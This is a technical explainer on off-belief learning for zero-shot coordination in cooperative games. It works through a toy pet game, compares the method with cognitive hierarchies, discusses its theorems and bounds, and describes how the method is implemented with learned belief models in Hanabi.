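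Off-belief learning solves the game starting with Bob, who moves last. If he sees the light, on or off, he assumes that Alice set it at random, so the two pets are still equally likely. Guessing has an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$, so he bails for 0.5. If Alice removed the barrier, he can see the pet regardless of her reason, so he names it and earns 10.

Alice knows how Bob will respond, so she can compare her options. The light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth $10 - 5 = 5$. She removes the barrier about 97% of the time at a temperature of 1, and practically always at lower temperatures.

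The experimental results fit this calculation. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with each method and then matched every Alice with every Bob. The pairs trained with off-belief learning scored 5 both with their own partners and across runs. Self-play pairs used the free light and scored 10 with their own partners. But "on" meant dog in some runs and cat in others, so across runs they scored +10 in about half of the pairings and -10 in the rest. Their average was about zero, which is less than they would have scored if Alice had ended the game at once.

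With grounded play, a familiar pair therefore scores 5 points lower, and strangers score about 5 points higher. These differences depend on how many points Alice loses by removing the barrier. She would remove it for a loss of up to 9 points, but would end the game instead if the loss were larger.

The result also depends on the base policy ignoring the pet. Suppose $\pi_0$ turns the light on for 53% of dogs and 47% of cats. When Bob sees the light on, he gives a dog a probability of 53%, so guessing "dog" is worth $0.53 \times 10 - 0.47 \times 10 = 0.6$, slightly more than bailing. If Bob always says "dog" when the light is on and "cat" when it is off, Alice can earn the full 10 by using the light and no longer needs to remove the barrier. A bias of 3 percentage points in $\pi_0$ has become a complete code in $\pi_1$. This is harmless if every designer uses the same biased $\pi_0$, because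 all their agents will share the code, but it is a problem if the bias comes from errors that differ between training runs.

### Why a random partner is the wrong one to plan for

Level-1 players in a cognitive hierarchy also treat past actions as random, but they expect future actions to be random too. A level-1 Alice therefore expects Bob to pick one of his three options at random even when he can see the pet. His average payoff would then be $(0.5 + 10 - 10)/3$, or about 0.17.

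| Alice's action | Value if Bob follows $\pi_1$ | Value if Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Set the light to on or off | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | -4.83 |

A level-1 Alice therefore ends the game, and Hu and colleagues found that trained level-1 agents did the same. The two methods differ only in what Alice expects Bob to do. Bob himself plays the same way under both. He moves last, so his best choice depends only on what he believes about the past, and both methods have him assume that Alice acted randomly.

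Meta AI counts both results as grounded, since a best response to a random player doesn't rely on a prior convention either. But that best response isn't the optimal grounded policy, because a player has no reason to give up reward to inform a partner who will ignore the information.

### Do higher levels miss the barrier too?

Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy never learn to remove the barrier. They report that these levels go straight from ending the game to an arbitrary code based on the light, with scores of +10 and -10 across runs. This is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. A level-1 Bob names the pet whenever he can see it, so a level-2 Alice responding to him chooses among options worth 0.5, 1 and 5, and should remove the barrier.

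The exact rule for building the levels might explain the discrepancy, but the paper describes that rule in two ways. In one passage a player's partners are at "lower levels", and in another they are one level below. The paper gives no weights for a mixture of levels.

If each level responds only to the one directly below, the level-2 Alice pays for the barrier, as just shown. If she responds to a mixture of level-0 and level-1 Bobs, she pays only when she expects more than about 59% of them to be at level 1. Camerer and colleagues suggest a default of 1.5 steps, which gives a share of 60%. The barrier is then worth 1.07, barely more than ending the game. If the two levels are weighted equally, it is worth only 0.08, so a level-2 Alice ends the game and a level-3 Alice is the first to pay.

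A mixture of levels that includes level 0 should never lead to a code. Only Alices who act randomly use the light, so Bob learns nothing from it and still bails when he sees it. Alices at higher levels then have no reason to use it. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) likewise states that cognitive hierarchies can never learn to signal with messages that have no grounded meaning.

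The codes may instead have come from noise in training. If each level trains only with the one directly below, a level-2 Bob trains with an Alice who always ends the game, so he never gets a turn. His reactions to the light then stay at their arbitrary starting values. If he happens to guess "dog" when the light is on and "cat" when it is off, a level-3 Alice can use this to earn 10, and a later Bob can learn the code from her. Another run might settle on the opposite code.

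This explanation is a guess, but Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own method. Their off-belief agents also diverged between runs at higher levels, which they attribute to rare states and to noise that grows from level to level. Their plots show both methods only at levels 1, 2 and 10, and the caption mentions arbitrary codes at level 10 for both. It is unclear from the text which rule the experiment used, so finding out would require checking the code notebook released with the paper.

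The comparison at level 1 is sound, since both the calculation and the experiment support it. The claim about higher levels probably reflects how the agents were trained more than any limit of cognitive hierarchies.

Hu and colleagues also make a more general argument, which holds up better in longer games. Only a level-1 player interprets her partner's actions as fully grounded, but she expects no cooperation in return. A level-2 player expects some cooperation but already draws inferences from what her level-1 partner chose to do. In the pet game there is nothing to infer, because a level-1 Alice ends the game whichever pet she sees. In Hanabi, a level-1 player's moves can depend on cards that her partner can't see, so a level-2 partner who counts on her cooperation also draws inferences from her choices. Off-belief learning lets players count on cooperation without drawing these inferences.

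### Games with nothing hidden

The two methods also differ when all players can see everything. The players then know exactly what has happened, so the base policy has no effect on their beliefs. Off-belief learning assumes that everyone will play as well as possible from that point on, so level 1 solves the game by working backwards from the last move.

A cognitive hierarchy can take much longer. Suppose Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again, and each player can either stop the game or carry on. The team scores 9 if a player stops at the first move, 7 at the second, 2 at the third, and 10 if nobody stops. With off-belief learning, Alice carries on at the third move because 10 is more than 2. Bob expects this at the second move, and Alice expects both at the first, so they both carry on and the team scores 10.

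A level-1 Bob expects Alice to choose at random at the third move. Carrying on is then worth $(2 + 10)/2 = 6$ to him, so he stops for 7. A level-1 Alice expects $(7 + 10)/2 = 8.5$ from carrying on at the first move, so she stops for 9. If each level responds to the one directly below, good play spreads backwards by one move per level:

| Level | Alice, first move | Bob, second move | Alice, third move |
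|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Stop | Carry on |
| 2 | Stop | Carry on | Carry on |
| 3 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |

Hu and colleagues note that a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves. In this game, no number of levels is enough if the hierarchy mixes all lower levels. Every Alice from level 1 up stops at the first move, so when Bob gets a turn, he concludes that he is playing with a random Alice. He then stops too, however high his level, which gives the Alice at the next level good reason to stop.

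## What off-belief learning guarantees, and under which conditions

The pet game is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, Hu and colleagues prove four theorems about off-belief learning, which apply when the game has a maximum length and only one player acts at a time. They cover whether $\pi_1$ is unique, how it compares with $\pi_0$, what happens when designers repeat the method, and when the result is grounded.

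### One policy for every designer

The first theorem is the uniqueness result mentioned earlier. For each base policy $\pi_0$ and each temperature $T$ above zero, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the last decision in each line of play. At that decision, the value of each action depends only on the rules and the belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$, and the softmax formula turns these values into one set of probabilities. One move earlier, the values depend on the rules, the belief and the probabilities just computed, so they also give only one set of probabilities. The same argument applies to every earlier move, back to the first.

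This argument fails for self-play, where the right belief at the last move depends on how the players choose their earlier moves, and the right earlier moves depend on how the partner will react at the last one. Neither can be worked out first, so self-play can settle on many different codes. In off-belief learning, the belief comes from $\pi_0$, which is known before the calculation starts.

Designers who each compute $\pi_1$ exactly therefore get the same policy, and their agents perform as well together as if one designer had built them all. Trained networks only approximate $\pi_1$, so they can still differ.

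The belief must also be well defined. If $\pi_0$ never takes some action, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero after that action. Hu and colleagues require $\pi_0$ to give every action a positive probability when they discuss a simple learning algorithm, but the exact calculation requires this too. A random player meets this condition, as does any softmax policy with $T$ above zero, so $\pi_1$ can serve as the next base policy.

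### Why the temperature has to be above zero

At a temperature of zero, an agent always takes a best action, but several actions may tie for best. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) makes the same distinction for models of human play, where a player can have several best responses but only one softmax response, a particular mix of actions.

The pet game shows why this matters if Bob gets 0 for quitting instead of 0.5. When he sees the light, he then expects 0 from saying "dog", saying "cat" or quitting. At zero temperature he can break the tie any way, such as by saying "dog" when the light is on and "cat" when it is off. Alice knows the pet, so she can then earn 10 with the light and has no reason to spend points on removing the barrier. This brings back the code, even though Bob never infers anything from the light. In another training run Bob may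 break the tie the other way, and a pair from the two runs loses 10.

At any positive temperature $T$, Bob picks each of his three options a third of the time. The light is then worth nothing to Alice, and at low temperatures she almost always removes the barrier. Bob mixes evenly however small $T$ gets, so letting $T$ approach zero gives a different result from setting it to zero.

A higher temperature $T$ also limits the damage from small errors. If an agent overrates one of two equally good actions by 0.01, it picks that action 50.2% of the time when $T$ is 1, 73% of the time when $T$ is 0.01, and almost always when $T$ is 0.001.

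The Hanabi agents don't have this protection. Hu and colleagues train them towards the value of the best action instead of a softmax average, and Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, ran the released agents so that they always took the action with the highest estimated value. Exact ties occur in Hanabi. A player who has received no hints has no grounded reason to discard one of her original five cards instead of another, but it would help her partner to know which one she will discard, in case it needs protecting. Level-1 agents from different runs still score almost as well together as with their own partners. Either these ties do little harm, or networks trained with the same code tend to break them the same way.

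### When players move at the same time

When two players move at once, the backward calculation has no last move to start from, because each player's values depend on what the other is about to do. In the smallest example, from Hu and colleagues, two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Off-belief learning is the same as self-play in this game, and it can settle on either A or B.

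A positive temperature doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Each player has only one softmax response to a given partner, but a solution requires a pair of policies that are softmax responses to each other, called a quantal response equilibrium. At least one always exists, but the matching game has three at $T = 0.25$: both players choose A about 98% of the time, both choose B about 98% of the time, or both choose A and B equally often.

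To handle simultaneous moves, Hu and colleagues put the moves in order and hide each one until everybody has moved. The real game is unchanged, but the later player now treats the other player's move as part of the past and assumes that $\pi_0$ chose it. The earlier player anticipates this and responds to it. If $\pi_0$ is uniformly random, the later player reasons like a level-1 player and the earlier one like a level-2 player.

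The order can change the outcome. Suppose a row player and a column player each choose A or B, and both receive the reward in this table:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4 | 2 |
| Row plays B | 0 | 3 |

Let $\pi_0$ be uniformly random and $T$ close to zero. If the row player goes first, the column player assumes that the row player chose at random. She expects $(4+0)/2 = 2$ from A and $(2+3)/2 = 2.5$ from B, so she plays B. The row player anticipates this and also plays B, because B then earns them 3 and A would earn them 2.

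If the column player goes first, the row player assumes a random partner. She expects $(4+2)/2 = 3$ from A and $(0+3)/2 = 1.5$ from B, so she plays A. The column player then plays A too, and they earn 4.

Designers therefore have to agree on the order as well as on $\pi_0$. If each designer puts their own agent first, the row agent plays B, the column agent plays A, and the team earns 0, which is less than it would earn if they had agreed on either order.

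The designers could agree to use whichever order earns more, which here leads to AA. But if AA were worth 3 instead of 4, the two orders would still lead to BB and AA, and both would earn 3. The designers would then have to agree on an arbitrary order, which zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues raise a similar objection to Other-Play. In one of their lever games, Other-Play's best policies make one particular player switch levers after a failed first round. Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of player arbitrary and would prefer both players to randomise. They accept arbitrary rules only where something like a central authority can recommend the same rule to everyone.

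Even with an agreed order, a unique policy can score poorly. In the matching game, the later player assumes a random partner, so A and B are each worth 0.5 to her, and she picks each with equal probability at any temperature above zero. The earlier player then also expects 0.5 from each option and does the same. They match half the time and earn 0.5 on average, while a pair trained together through self-play earns 1. However, 0.5 is the best possible average for strangers who share no labels for the options.

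Off-belief learning does less well in the ten-lever game. If the temperature is low enough, both players pick at random among the nine equal levers, as they do in level-k reasoning with a random level 0. They earn about 0.11 on average, whereas strangers could get 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever.

### How $\pi_1$ compares with $\pi_0$

Hu and colleagues also prove that a team playing $\pi_1$ does at least nearly as well as a team playing $\pi_0$:

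$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max}T}{e},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of steps and $e$ is about 2.718. The last term disappears as $T$ approaches zero.

The proof switches the team from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ one step at a time, starting from the last step. Suppose the team plays $\pi_0$ up to and including step $t$, and $\pi_1$ afterwards. When step $t$ is switched to $\pi_1$ too, all earlier moves still come from $\pi_0$, so the belief that $\pi_1$ uses at this step is correct. The best action under that belief is at least as good as $\pi_0$'s action, and the softmax choice is only slightly worse than the best. Repeating this back to the first step gives a team that plays $\pi_1$ throughout, with at most $t_{\max}$ small losses. The assumption that earlier moves came from $\pi_0$ is true at each step when that step is switched, although it is false for the finished team.

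Hu and colleagues put these losses at no more than $T/e$ per step, but this bound is too low because their derivation divides a negative sum by the number of actions when it should divide by a smaller number. For example, with $T = 1$ and three actions worth 0, -1.5 and -1.5, a softmax player picks the best action 69% of the time and loses 0.46 on average, which is more than $1/e$, or 0.37.

The published figure is correct for two actions. For $n$ actions, *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves a bound of $T \ln n$ per step. The theorem therefore holds with $t_{\max}T\ln n$ as its last term, which also vanishes as $T$ approaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) derives a similar bound of $T\ln n/(1-\gamma)$ for tasks with no fixed end, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$.

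A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 possible actions, and Hu and colleagues record games of up to 80 steps. With the correction, the temperature $T$ would have to be below about 0.004 to guarantee a loss of less than one point, rather than the 0.034 that the published bound would allow.

With a random $\pi_0$, the theorem guarantees little. Two random players in the pet game lose 0.875 points on average, so the theorem only rules out expected scores below about -0.875, whereas $\pi_1$ earns 5. The guarantee also assumes that everyone plays $\pi_1$. If Alice removes the barrier and Bob still acts at random, their expected score is -4.83, much lower than that of two random players.

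The theorem becomes more useful when designers repeat the method, using each $\pi_1$ as the next base policy. Apart from the temperature term, the score then cannot fall from one level to the next. This also holds for strangers who have computed the same policies.

### When repeating the method changes nothing

Repeating off-belief learning may eventually return the same policy it was given, which is called a fixed point. Hu and colleagues prove that any fixed point is approximately a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating alone, even in situations that normal play never reaches. The gain is again at most $t_{\max}T/e$, or $t_{\max}T\ln n$ after the correction. They don't prove that repetition always leads to a fixed point.

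At a fixed point, the policy assumed for the past is also the policy assumed for the future. The players' beliefs about each other are therefore correct, and each move is close to the best available, so a player can't gain much by changing a single move. The proof extends this result to several changes using the one-shot deviation principle. If a plan changes several moves, the last change can't help much by itself, so the player can drop it without losing much. The same then applies to the change before it, and so on until no changes are left.

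Just before this theorem, the paper states that fixed points of the learning rule are "not guaranteed to be equilibria", but it doesn't explain how to reconcile the two statements. The quoted statement may refer to exact equilibria, since a softmax player sometimes takes a worse action. More likely, it refers to $\pi_1$, the policy that training converges to for a given $\pi_0$. That policy can be far from any equilibrium.

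In a variant of the pet game, Alice sees the pet and sets the light to on or off. The team gets 1 point if the light is on for a dog or off for a cat, but Bob learns about this point only when the game is over. He sees the light, then either guesses the pet, for 10 points if he is right and -10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5. At a low temperature, Alice takes the point, so the light always matches the pet. Bob still treats the light as random and quits, and the team earns 1.5. He could have earned 10 instead of 0.5 by trusting the light, so $\pi_1$ isn't an equilibrium. If the designers then use $\pi_1$ as the base policy, Bob trusts the light and the team earns 11, and further repetition changes nothing.

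In the original pet game, $\pi_1$ is already a fixed point. Alice's rare uses of the light don't depend on the pet, so Bob learns as little from the light under $\pi_1$ as under $\pi_0$. Neither player can beat 5 points by changing strategy alone, though a pair with a shared code would earn 10. So a fixed point can be an equilibrium without being the best one.

### A random Hanabi player gives a little away

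The last theorem is the earlier result that, as $T$ approaches zero, any base policy that depends only on public information leads to an optimal grounded policy. The proof combines the cancellation already described with the softmax formula, which puts all its weight on the best actions in this limit.

A uniformly random Hanabi player doesn't quite meet this condition because the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand, which isn't public.

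Suppose Bob holds just two cards and knows that one of them is a blue 1. Alice picks a legal hint at random and says "green", which points out the other card. From the rules and the cards he can see, Bob knows that this card is equally likely to be a green 1 or a green 2. If it is a 1, Alice had three legal hints ("green", "blue" and "1"). If it is a 2, she had four, because she could also have said "2". She was therefore more likely to say "green" if the card is a 1:

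$$P(\text{green 1} \mid \text{"green"}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

The probability has risen from 50% to 57%, although Alice had no intention of telling him anything about the rank.

The leak is smaller if Alice chooses at random among all her legal moves. With five cards to play or discard, she has 13 legal moves in one case and 14 in the other, so the probability rises only to 52%. But now every move leaks information. Even a discard makes the green 1 slightly more likely, because Alice had a 1 in 13 chance of choosing it in one case and a 1 in 14 chance in the other.

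Fukushima and colleagues describe a random partner who leaks nothing. He picks one of Bob's cards at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. In the example, he says "green" a quarter of the time whichever card Bob holds, so the probability stays at 50%. More generally, a partner leaks nothing if his choice depends on the hidden cards only through the response it produces, such as which cards a hint points out.

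They simulated both kinds of partner and measured the convention gap, which is the failure rate predicted from literal information minus the observed failure rate of the cards played. When the partner chose uniformly among legal hints, the gap depended on how the other player used them:

- It was 0.53 percentage points for a player who played a random card on half of her turns.
- It was 0.44 points for one who always played the newest card that the latest hint had pointed out.
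- It was 0.10 points, too small to tell apart from zero, for one who played only her safest card, and only if its predicted risk of failure was 35% or less.

With partners who picked a card first, the gap was -0.01 points over about 2 million plays, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

The released level-1 agents have a larger gap of 1.57 points when they play with copies of themselves. This doesn't show that they read hidden meanings into hints, because their partners choose useful hints. The hinted cards may therefore be playable more often than the literal content suggests, even if the player receiving the hint ignores this.

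The leak doesn't make agents incompatible, because designers who use the same random $\pi_0$ all get the same leak. It matters only where a decision is very close, as in the original pet game, where Bob starts guessing as soon as he thinks one pet is more than 52.5% likely. Designers who want a strictly grounded policy could choose a base policy whose hints start from a randomly picked card.

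## Computing off-belief policies with neural networks

All these guarantees assume an exact $\pi_1$. In a small game, a designer can compute it by working backwards from the last move, filling in a table with a row for every history and a column for every action. The pet game needs only a handful of rows. In Hanabi, the first row alone would require averaging over several million possible hands, and there are far too many histories to list. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the table with a neural network and estimate the values from simulated games.

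### Q-OBL and its wasted games

The simplest learning method in "Off-Belief Learning" is Q-OBL. To learn the values at step $t$, all players follow $\pi_0$ up to that step and $\pi_1$ from then on. Because $\pi_0$ produced the past play, the hidden cards in the simulator already have the right distribution, and the rewards that follow an action give an unbiased estimate of its value.

Most of each simulated game is useless for this purpose, because only the first move by $\pi_1$ follows a history generated entirely by $\pi_0$. By the player's next turn, her partner has chosen a move using $\pi_1$, and the real hidden cards are correlated with that choice.

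The larger problem is that $\pi_1$ must handle situations that $\pi_0$ hardly ever reaches. A random Hanabi player plays a card on roughly three turns in ten. Only the 1s are playable at the start, and they make up 30% of the deck, so about 70% of early plays fail. A random team therefore loses a life about every five turns, and its games typically end after about 14 turns with a point or two on the piles. A good team has to make decisions on turn 50 with 18 points on the piles, but Q-OBL would almost never produce games that reach such positions for $\pi_1$ to learn from. A base policy that seldom plays cards would survive longer, but its piles would stay just as low.

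### Learned beliefs and fictitious transitions

Learned-belief off-belief learning gets around this by taking histories from one policy and hidden cards from another. The designers first train a belief model, a network that samples hidden cards consistent with a player's history, on games played by $\pi_0$. The agents then play their training games with the current version of $\pi_1$, so they reach the situations that matter. Each turn of a two-player game goes as follows:

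1. The player whose turn it is has the history $\tau^i_t$. She chooses an action $a_t$ with her current policy, or sometimes at random in order to explore.
2. The belief model samples a hand that she might hold if $\pi_0$ had produced all the past actions.
3. The simulator copies the game and swaps her real hand for the sampled one, leaving everything she can see unchanged. It applies $a_t$ in the copy, which gives a reward $r'_t$.
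4. Her partner sees the sampled hand and replies with its current policy, which gives a reward $r'_{t+1}$.
5. The simulator adds these two rewards to the network's estimate of her best next action in the copy. The sum is the learning target for $a_t$.
6. The simulator discards the copy, and the real game continues with $a_t$ and the real cards.

The simulated steps in the copy are called fictitious transitions. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and these targets:

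$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \Big[r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q_{\hat\theta}(a \mid \tau'^{\,i}_{t+2}) - Q_\theta(a_t \mid \tau^i_t)\Big]^2.$$

The primes mark quantities from the copy, and $\hat\theta$ is a slightly older version of the weights, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. Only the last term uses the real game, and it uses only what the player could see there, not the rewards.

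This target differs slightly from the value $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$ defined earlier, which follows each sampled course of events to the end of the game. The target follows it for one round and then uses the network's estimate for the player's next history. That estimate assumes all past actions were random, including the reply her partner just chose with $\pi_1$. Suppose the partner's hint makes a card 80% likely to be playable by its literal content, but 95% of the cards that $\pi_1$ hints at this way are playable. The player plays the card either way, but the play is worth 0.95 points under the definition and only 0.8 under the estimate. The network therefore tends to undervalue moves that let a partner give a helpful hint. This makes the agents a little too cautious, but it doesn't introduce a convention.

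### One turn in Hanabi

The green card from the first example shows what the sampling does. The green pile shows a 1, Alice has just told Bob that one of his cards is green, and he can see no other green card. Early in training, Alice happens to name colours only for playable cards, so the card really is a green 2.

Bob tries playing the card. In the real game, it joins the pile and the team scores a point. An ordinary Q-learner learns action values from real outcomes, so it would raise its estimate of the value of playing a card after a colour hint, and Alice's habit would start to become a convention.

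In off-belief learning, the belief model samples a new hand for Bob. Because the model was trained on games with random hints, the hinted card is a green 2 in only about two of every nine samples. Suppose it is a green 4 instead. In the copied game, the play fails and the team loses a life, so the first reward is 0. Alice's policy then responds to a game in which Bob held the 4, and she plays a red 1 that an earlier hint identified, for a reward of 1. If the network values Bob's best next move at 9, the target is $0 + 1 + 9 = 10$. If the sampled card had been a green 2, Bob would have scored a point without losing a life, and the target might have been $1 + 1 + 10 = 12$.

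Over many such turns, the average target for playing the card is

$$\tfrac{2}{9} \times 12 + \tfrac{7}{9} \times 10 \approx 10.4.$$

If Bob can get 11 by keeping the card and giving Alice a hint, he learns to do that. An ordinary Q-learner would average the real outcomes of playing the card, get 12, and learn to play it.

### Giving the agent the grounded belief as an input

The green card also shows why an ordinary Q-learner can still develop conventions when it gets the grounded belief as an input. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to calculate such a belief in Hanabi. For each card in a hand, the method counts the remaining copies of every card type and rules out the types that the hints exclude. It then corrects for the other cards in the hand and repeats this correction until the numbers stop changing. For example, if hints had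 already identified another of Bob's cards as a green 2, only one green 2 would be left among eight green cards, so the chance that the newly hinted card is a 2 would be 1 in 8 instead of 2 in 9.

In the example above, Bob's input would give a probability of 2/9 to each green card from 1 to 4 and 1/9 to the 5. But once Alice has her habit, the card is playable in every real game that produces this input, and playing it returns 12 on average. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't make the network treat 2/9 as a probability. The network learns to play the card when it sees this pattern of numbers because a return of 12 tends to follow. An off-belief agent can safely take Alice's exact moves as an input, because its targets don't reward it for reading anything into them.

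### Sampling a hand card by card

The belief model comes from *Learned Belief Search*, a method that lets an agent look ahead during play. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, describe it, the model has two parts. The first is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the player's observations in order and condenses them into a list of numbers. The second uses this list to predict the player's own cards $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ one at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

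$$P(c_{1:n} \mid \tau^i) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(c_j \mid \tau^i, c_{1:j-1}).$$

Each prediction is a choice among 25 card types, which is far easier for a network than a choice among millions of hands. Each prediction also depends on the earlier ones. If the model has just predicted that the oldest card is the deck's only green 5, it can avoid predicting a green 5 for the next card.

In training, the simulator knows which cards the player really holds, and the loss is

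$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(c_j \mid \tau^i, c_{1:j-1}).$$

If the model gave the real card a probability of 50%, that card adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gave 5%, the card adds 3.0. While the model trains, simulators keep playing new games with a fixed policy, so the model can't memorise a limited set of hands.

The search experiments suggest that sampled hands are accurate enough to be useful. An agent that searched with hands sampled from this model got 55 to 91% of the benefit of searching with exact beliefs, using between a thirty-sixth and a fifth of the computation. The agent discarded any sampled hand that contradicted what it could see. In those experiments, however, the partner followed the policy that the model had learned from. Off-belief learning uses the model in a harder setting because, as *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues) points out,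 the model's inputs in training games differ from those it learned from.

### A memory that holds only public information

Alice's policy depends on everything she has seen, including Bob's cards, which she has been looking at since the start of the game. If the simulator swaps his green 2 for a green 4, her network's memory has to change to match. With an ordinary recurrent network, the simulator would have to replay the whole game for every sampled hand to update that memory.

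*Learned Belief Search* avoids this with a public LSTM, which takes in only what both players know, such as hints, discards and the piles. A separate network without memory takes in the same public information and the partner's current hand. The agent multiplies the two networks' outputs element by element and computes the action values from the result. The simulator can then swap in a new hand by rerunning only the network without memory.

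Alice loses no information this way, because she can reconstruct everything she has seen from the public record and her current view of Bob's hand. Every card that has left his hand is now face up, and the public record shows when he drew each card he still holds. The same would not be true in a game where players glimpse private facts that never become public.

None of these networks is large by current standards. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) lists 5.9 million parameters for a Hanabi policy network with a similar design and just over 7 million for a card-by-card belief network.

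### Stored targets and inherited weights

A recurrent network usually trains on whole games because it has to rebuild its memory from the first move. In off-belief learning, a separate copy of the game also branches off at every turn, and recomputing all these branches each time a game comes up in training would take a lot of extra computation. Hu and colleagues therefore have the simulators calculate the training targets during play and store them with the real history. The network keeps changing in the meantime, so it learns from slightly outdated targets.

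Training at level 2 and above starts from the weights of the level below instead of random ones. This saves training because most of what a level-1 agent has learned about Hanabi is still useful at level 2. It probably also makes agents from separate runs more compatible, because in rare situations the new agents keep the habits of level 1, which differ little between runs. Agents trained from random weights would react to those situations in arbitrary ways that differ from run to run.

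### Later code and a simpler rival

Meta AI released the code with the paper and put an interactive demo online. The archive of trained agents contains five runs for each level. Fukushima and Puphal note that it also includes a fifth level that the original results leave out. Many later studies use these agents without retraining them. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), for example, compares its own agents with the released two-player ones.

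Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues published a new implementation called JAX-OBL with *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). They kept the public LSTM but replaced Q-learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. They trained four runs up to level 6 for two players and up to level 4 for three.

Forkel and colleagues also tested PPO in ordinary self-play, with no belief model and no levels. PPO normally includes a small bonus for entropy, which measures how random a policy is. They varied the size of this bonus and had the agents always take their most probable action after training. The table shows average scores with an agent's own partners and in cross-play.

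| Method | Two players, own partners | Two players, cross-play | Three players, own partners | Three players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original off-belief agents, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |
| JAX-OBL, level 6 (two players) or 4 (three players) | 24.35 | 24.30 | 24.48 | 24.47 |
| PPO self-play, entropy bonus 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| PPO self-play, entropy bonus 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.48 | 24.28 |

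The new off-belief agents score higher than the original ones, and they score almost as high with independently trained partners as in self-play. With two players, part of the gain could come from the two extra levels. With three players, both versions stop at level 4, so the gain of almost 1.5 points in cross-play must come from the new algorithm, the network or the training, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

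In the last two rows, a standard self-play method with a larger entropy bonus matches or slightly beats off-belief learning in two-player Hanabi cross-play. With the public LSTM, it also reached 24.55 with three players. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, exact training leads to the same policy from every starting point. Each player's policy is then a softmax over its action values, with the size of the bonus as the temperature. This is the same form as $\pi_1$, but the players interpret past actions using the policy they actually follow.

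Off-belief learning gives a unique policy at any temperature above zero, while self-play may need a high temperature to do so, which can rule out good play. Forkel and colleagues show this with a pet game in which ending the game and quitting are both worth 1. When the penalty for removing the barrier is 3 points, high-entropy agents learn to remove it. When the penalty is 8, they end the game instead, because Bob acts partly at random and is too unreliable to justify the penalty. An off-belief Alice with a low temperature still removes the barrier, because she can count on Bob to name the pet he sees, which makes removing it worth $10 - 8 = 2$ to her. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the entropy bonus closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only when it was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

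## Adding levels: how conventions grow out of grounded play

The off-belief agents in those last comparisons were at levels 4 and 6, so their designers had applied the method four or six times in a row. Level 1 is the grounded policy $\pi_1$, which becomes the base policy for level 2, $\pi_2$, and so on. Each new level uses a new belief model, trained on games that the previous level plays.

A level-2 agent therefore interprets past actions with the belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_1}$ and expects everyone to follow $\pi_2$ from now on. Each level adds a step of inference about the past without making the agent expect worse play in the future.

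Unlike Alice in the pet game, level-1 players in Hanabi base their actions on what their partners can't see, so level-2 players can learn something from those actions.

### What a missing hint reveals

Hu and colleagues describe one inference that first becomes possible at level 2. If a partner avoids an action that looks beneficial, such as pointing out a playable card in Hanabi, she probably has private information that makes it less beneficial.

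Suppose Bob holds a card that nobody has hinted at, and the literal odds give it a 30% chance of being playable. At level 1, he assumes that Alice's hints are random, so her silence about the card tells him next to nothing. At level 2, he assumes that she plays like a level-1 agent. Say that such an agent would point out the card on half of her turns if it were playable, but on only a tenth of them if it weren't. After three turns without a hint, and with no change to the piles, the chance that it is playable has dropped to

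$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5^3}{0.3 \times 0.5^3 + 0.7 \times 0.9^3} \approx 7\%.$$

The released agents seem to differ in this way. Fukushima and colleagues looked at plays of cards that no hint had pointed out. Compared with the literal odds, these plays failed 11.7 percentage points more often at level 1 and 6.5 points less often at level 2. Level-2 agents also made far fewer of them (375 in 1,000 games, compared with 990). This is probably because level-1 agents hint at useful cards, so a card they pass over is less likely to be playable than its literal odds suggest, but only agents at level 2 and above take this into account.

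A partner's silence can also be a sign that a card is safe to play. When level-5 agents play a newly drawn card without a hint, they fail 23.5 percentage points less often than the literal odds imply. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the partner might have stepped in if the card had been dangerous to play.

### How the order of hints becomes a signal

A level-1 player often needs two hints to identify a card, so her partner has to decide which one to give first. Hu and colleagues found that level-1 agents start with the hint that gives the partner the better chance of having a playable card, judged from public information alone.

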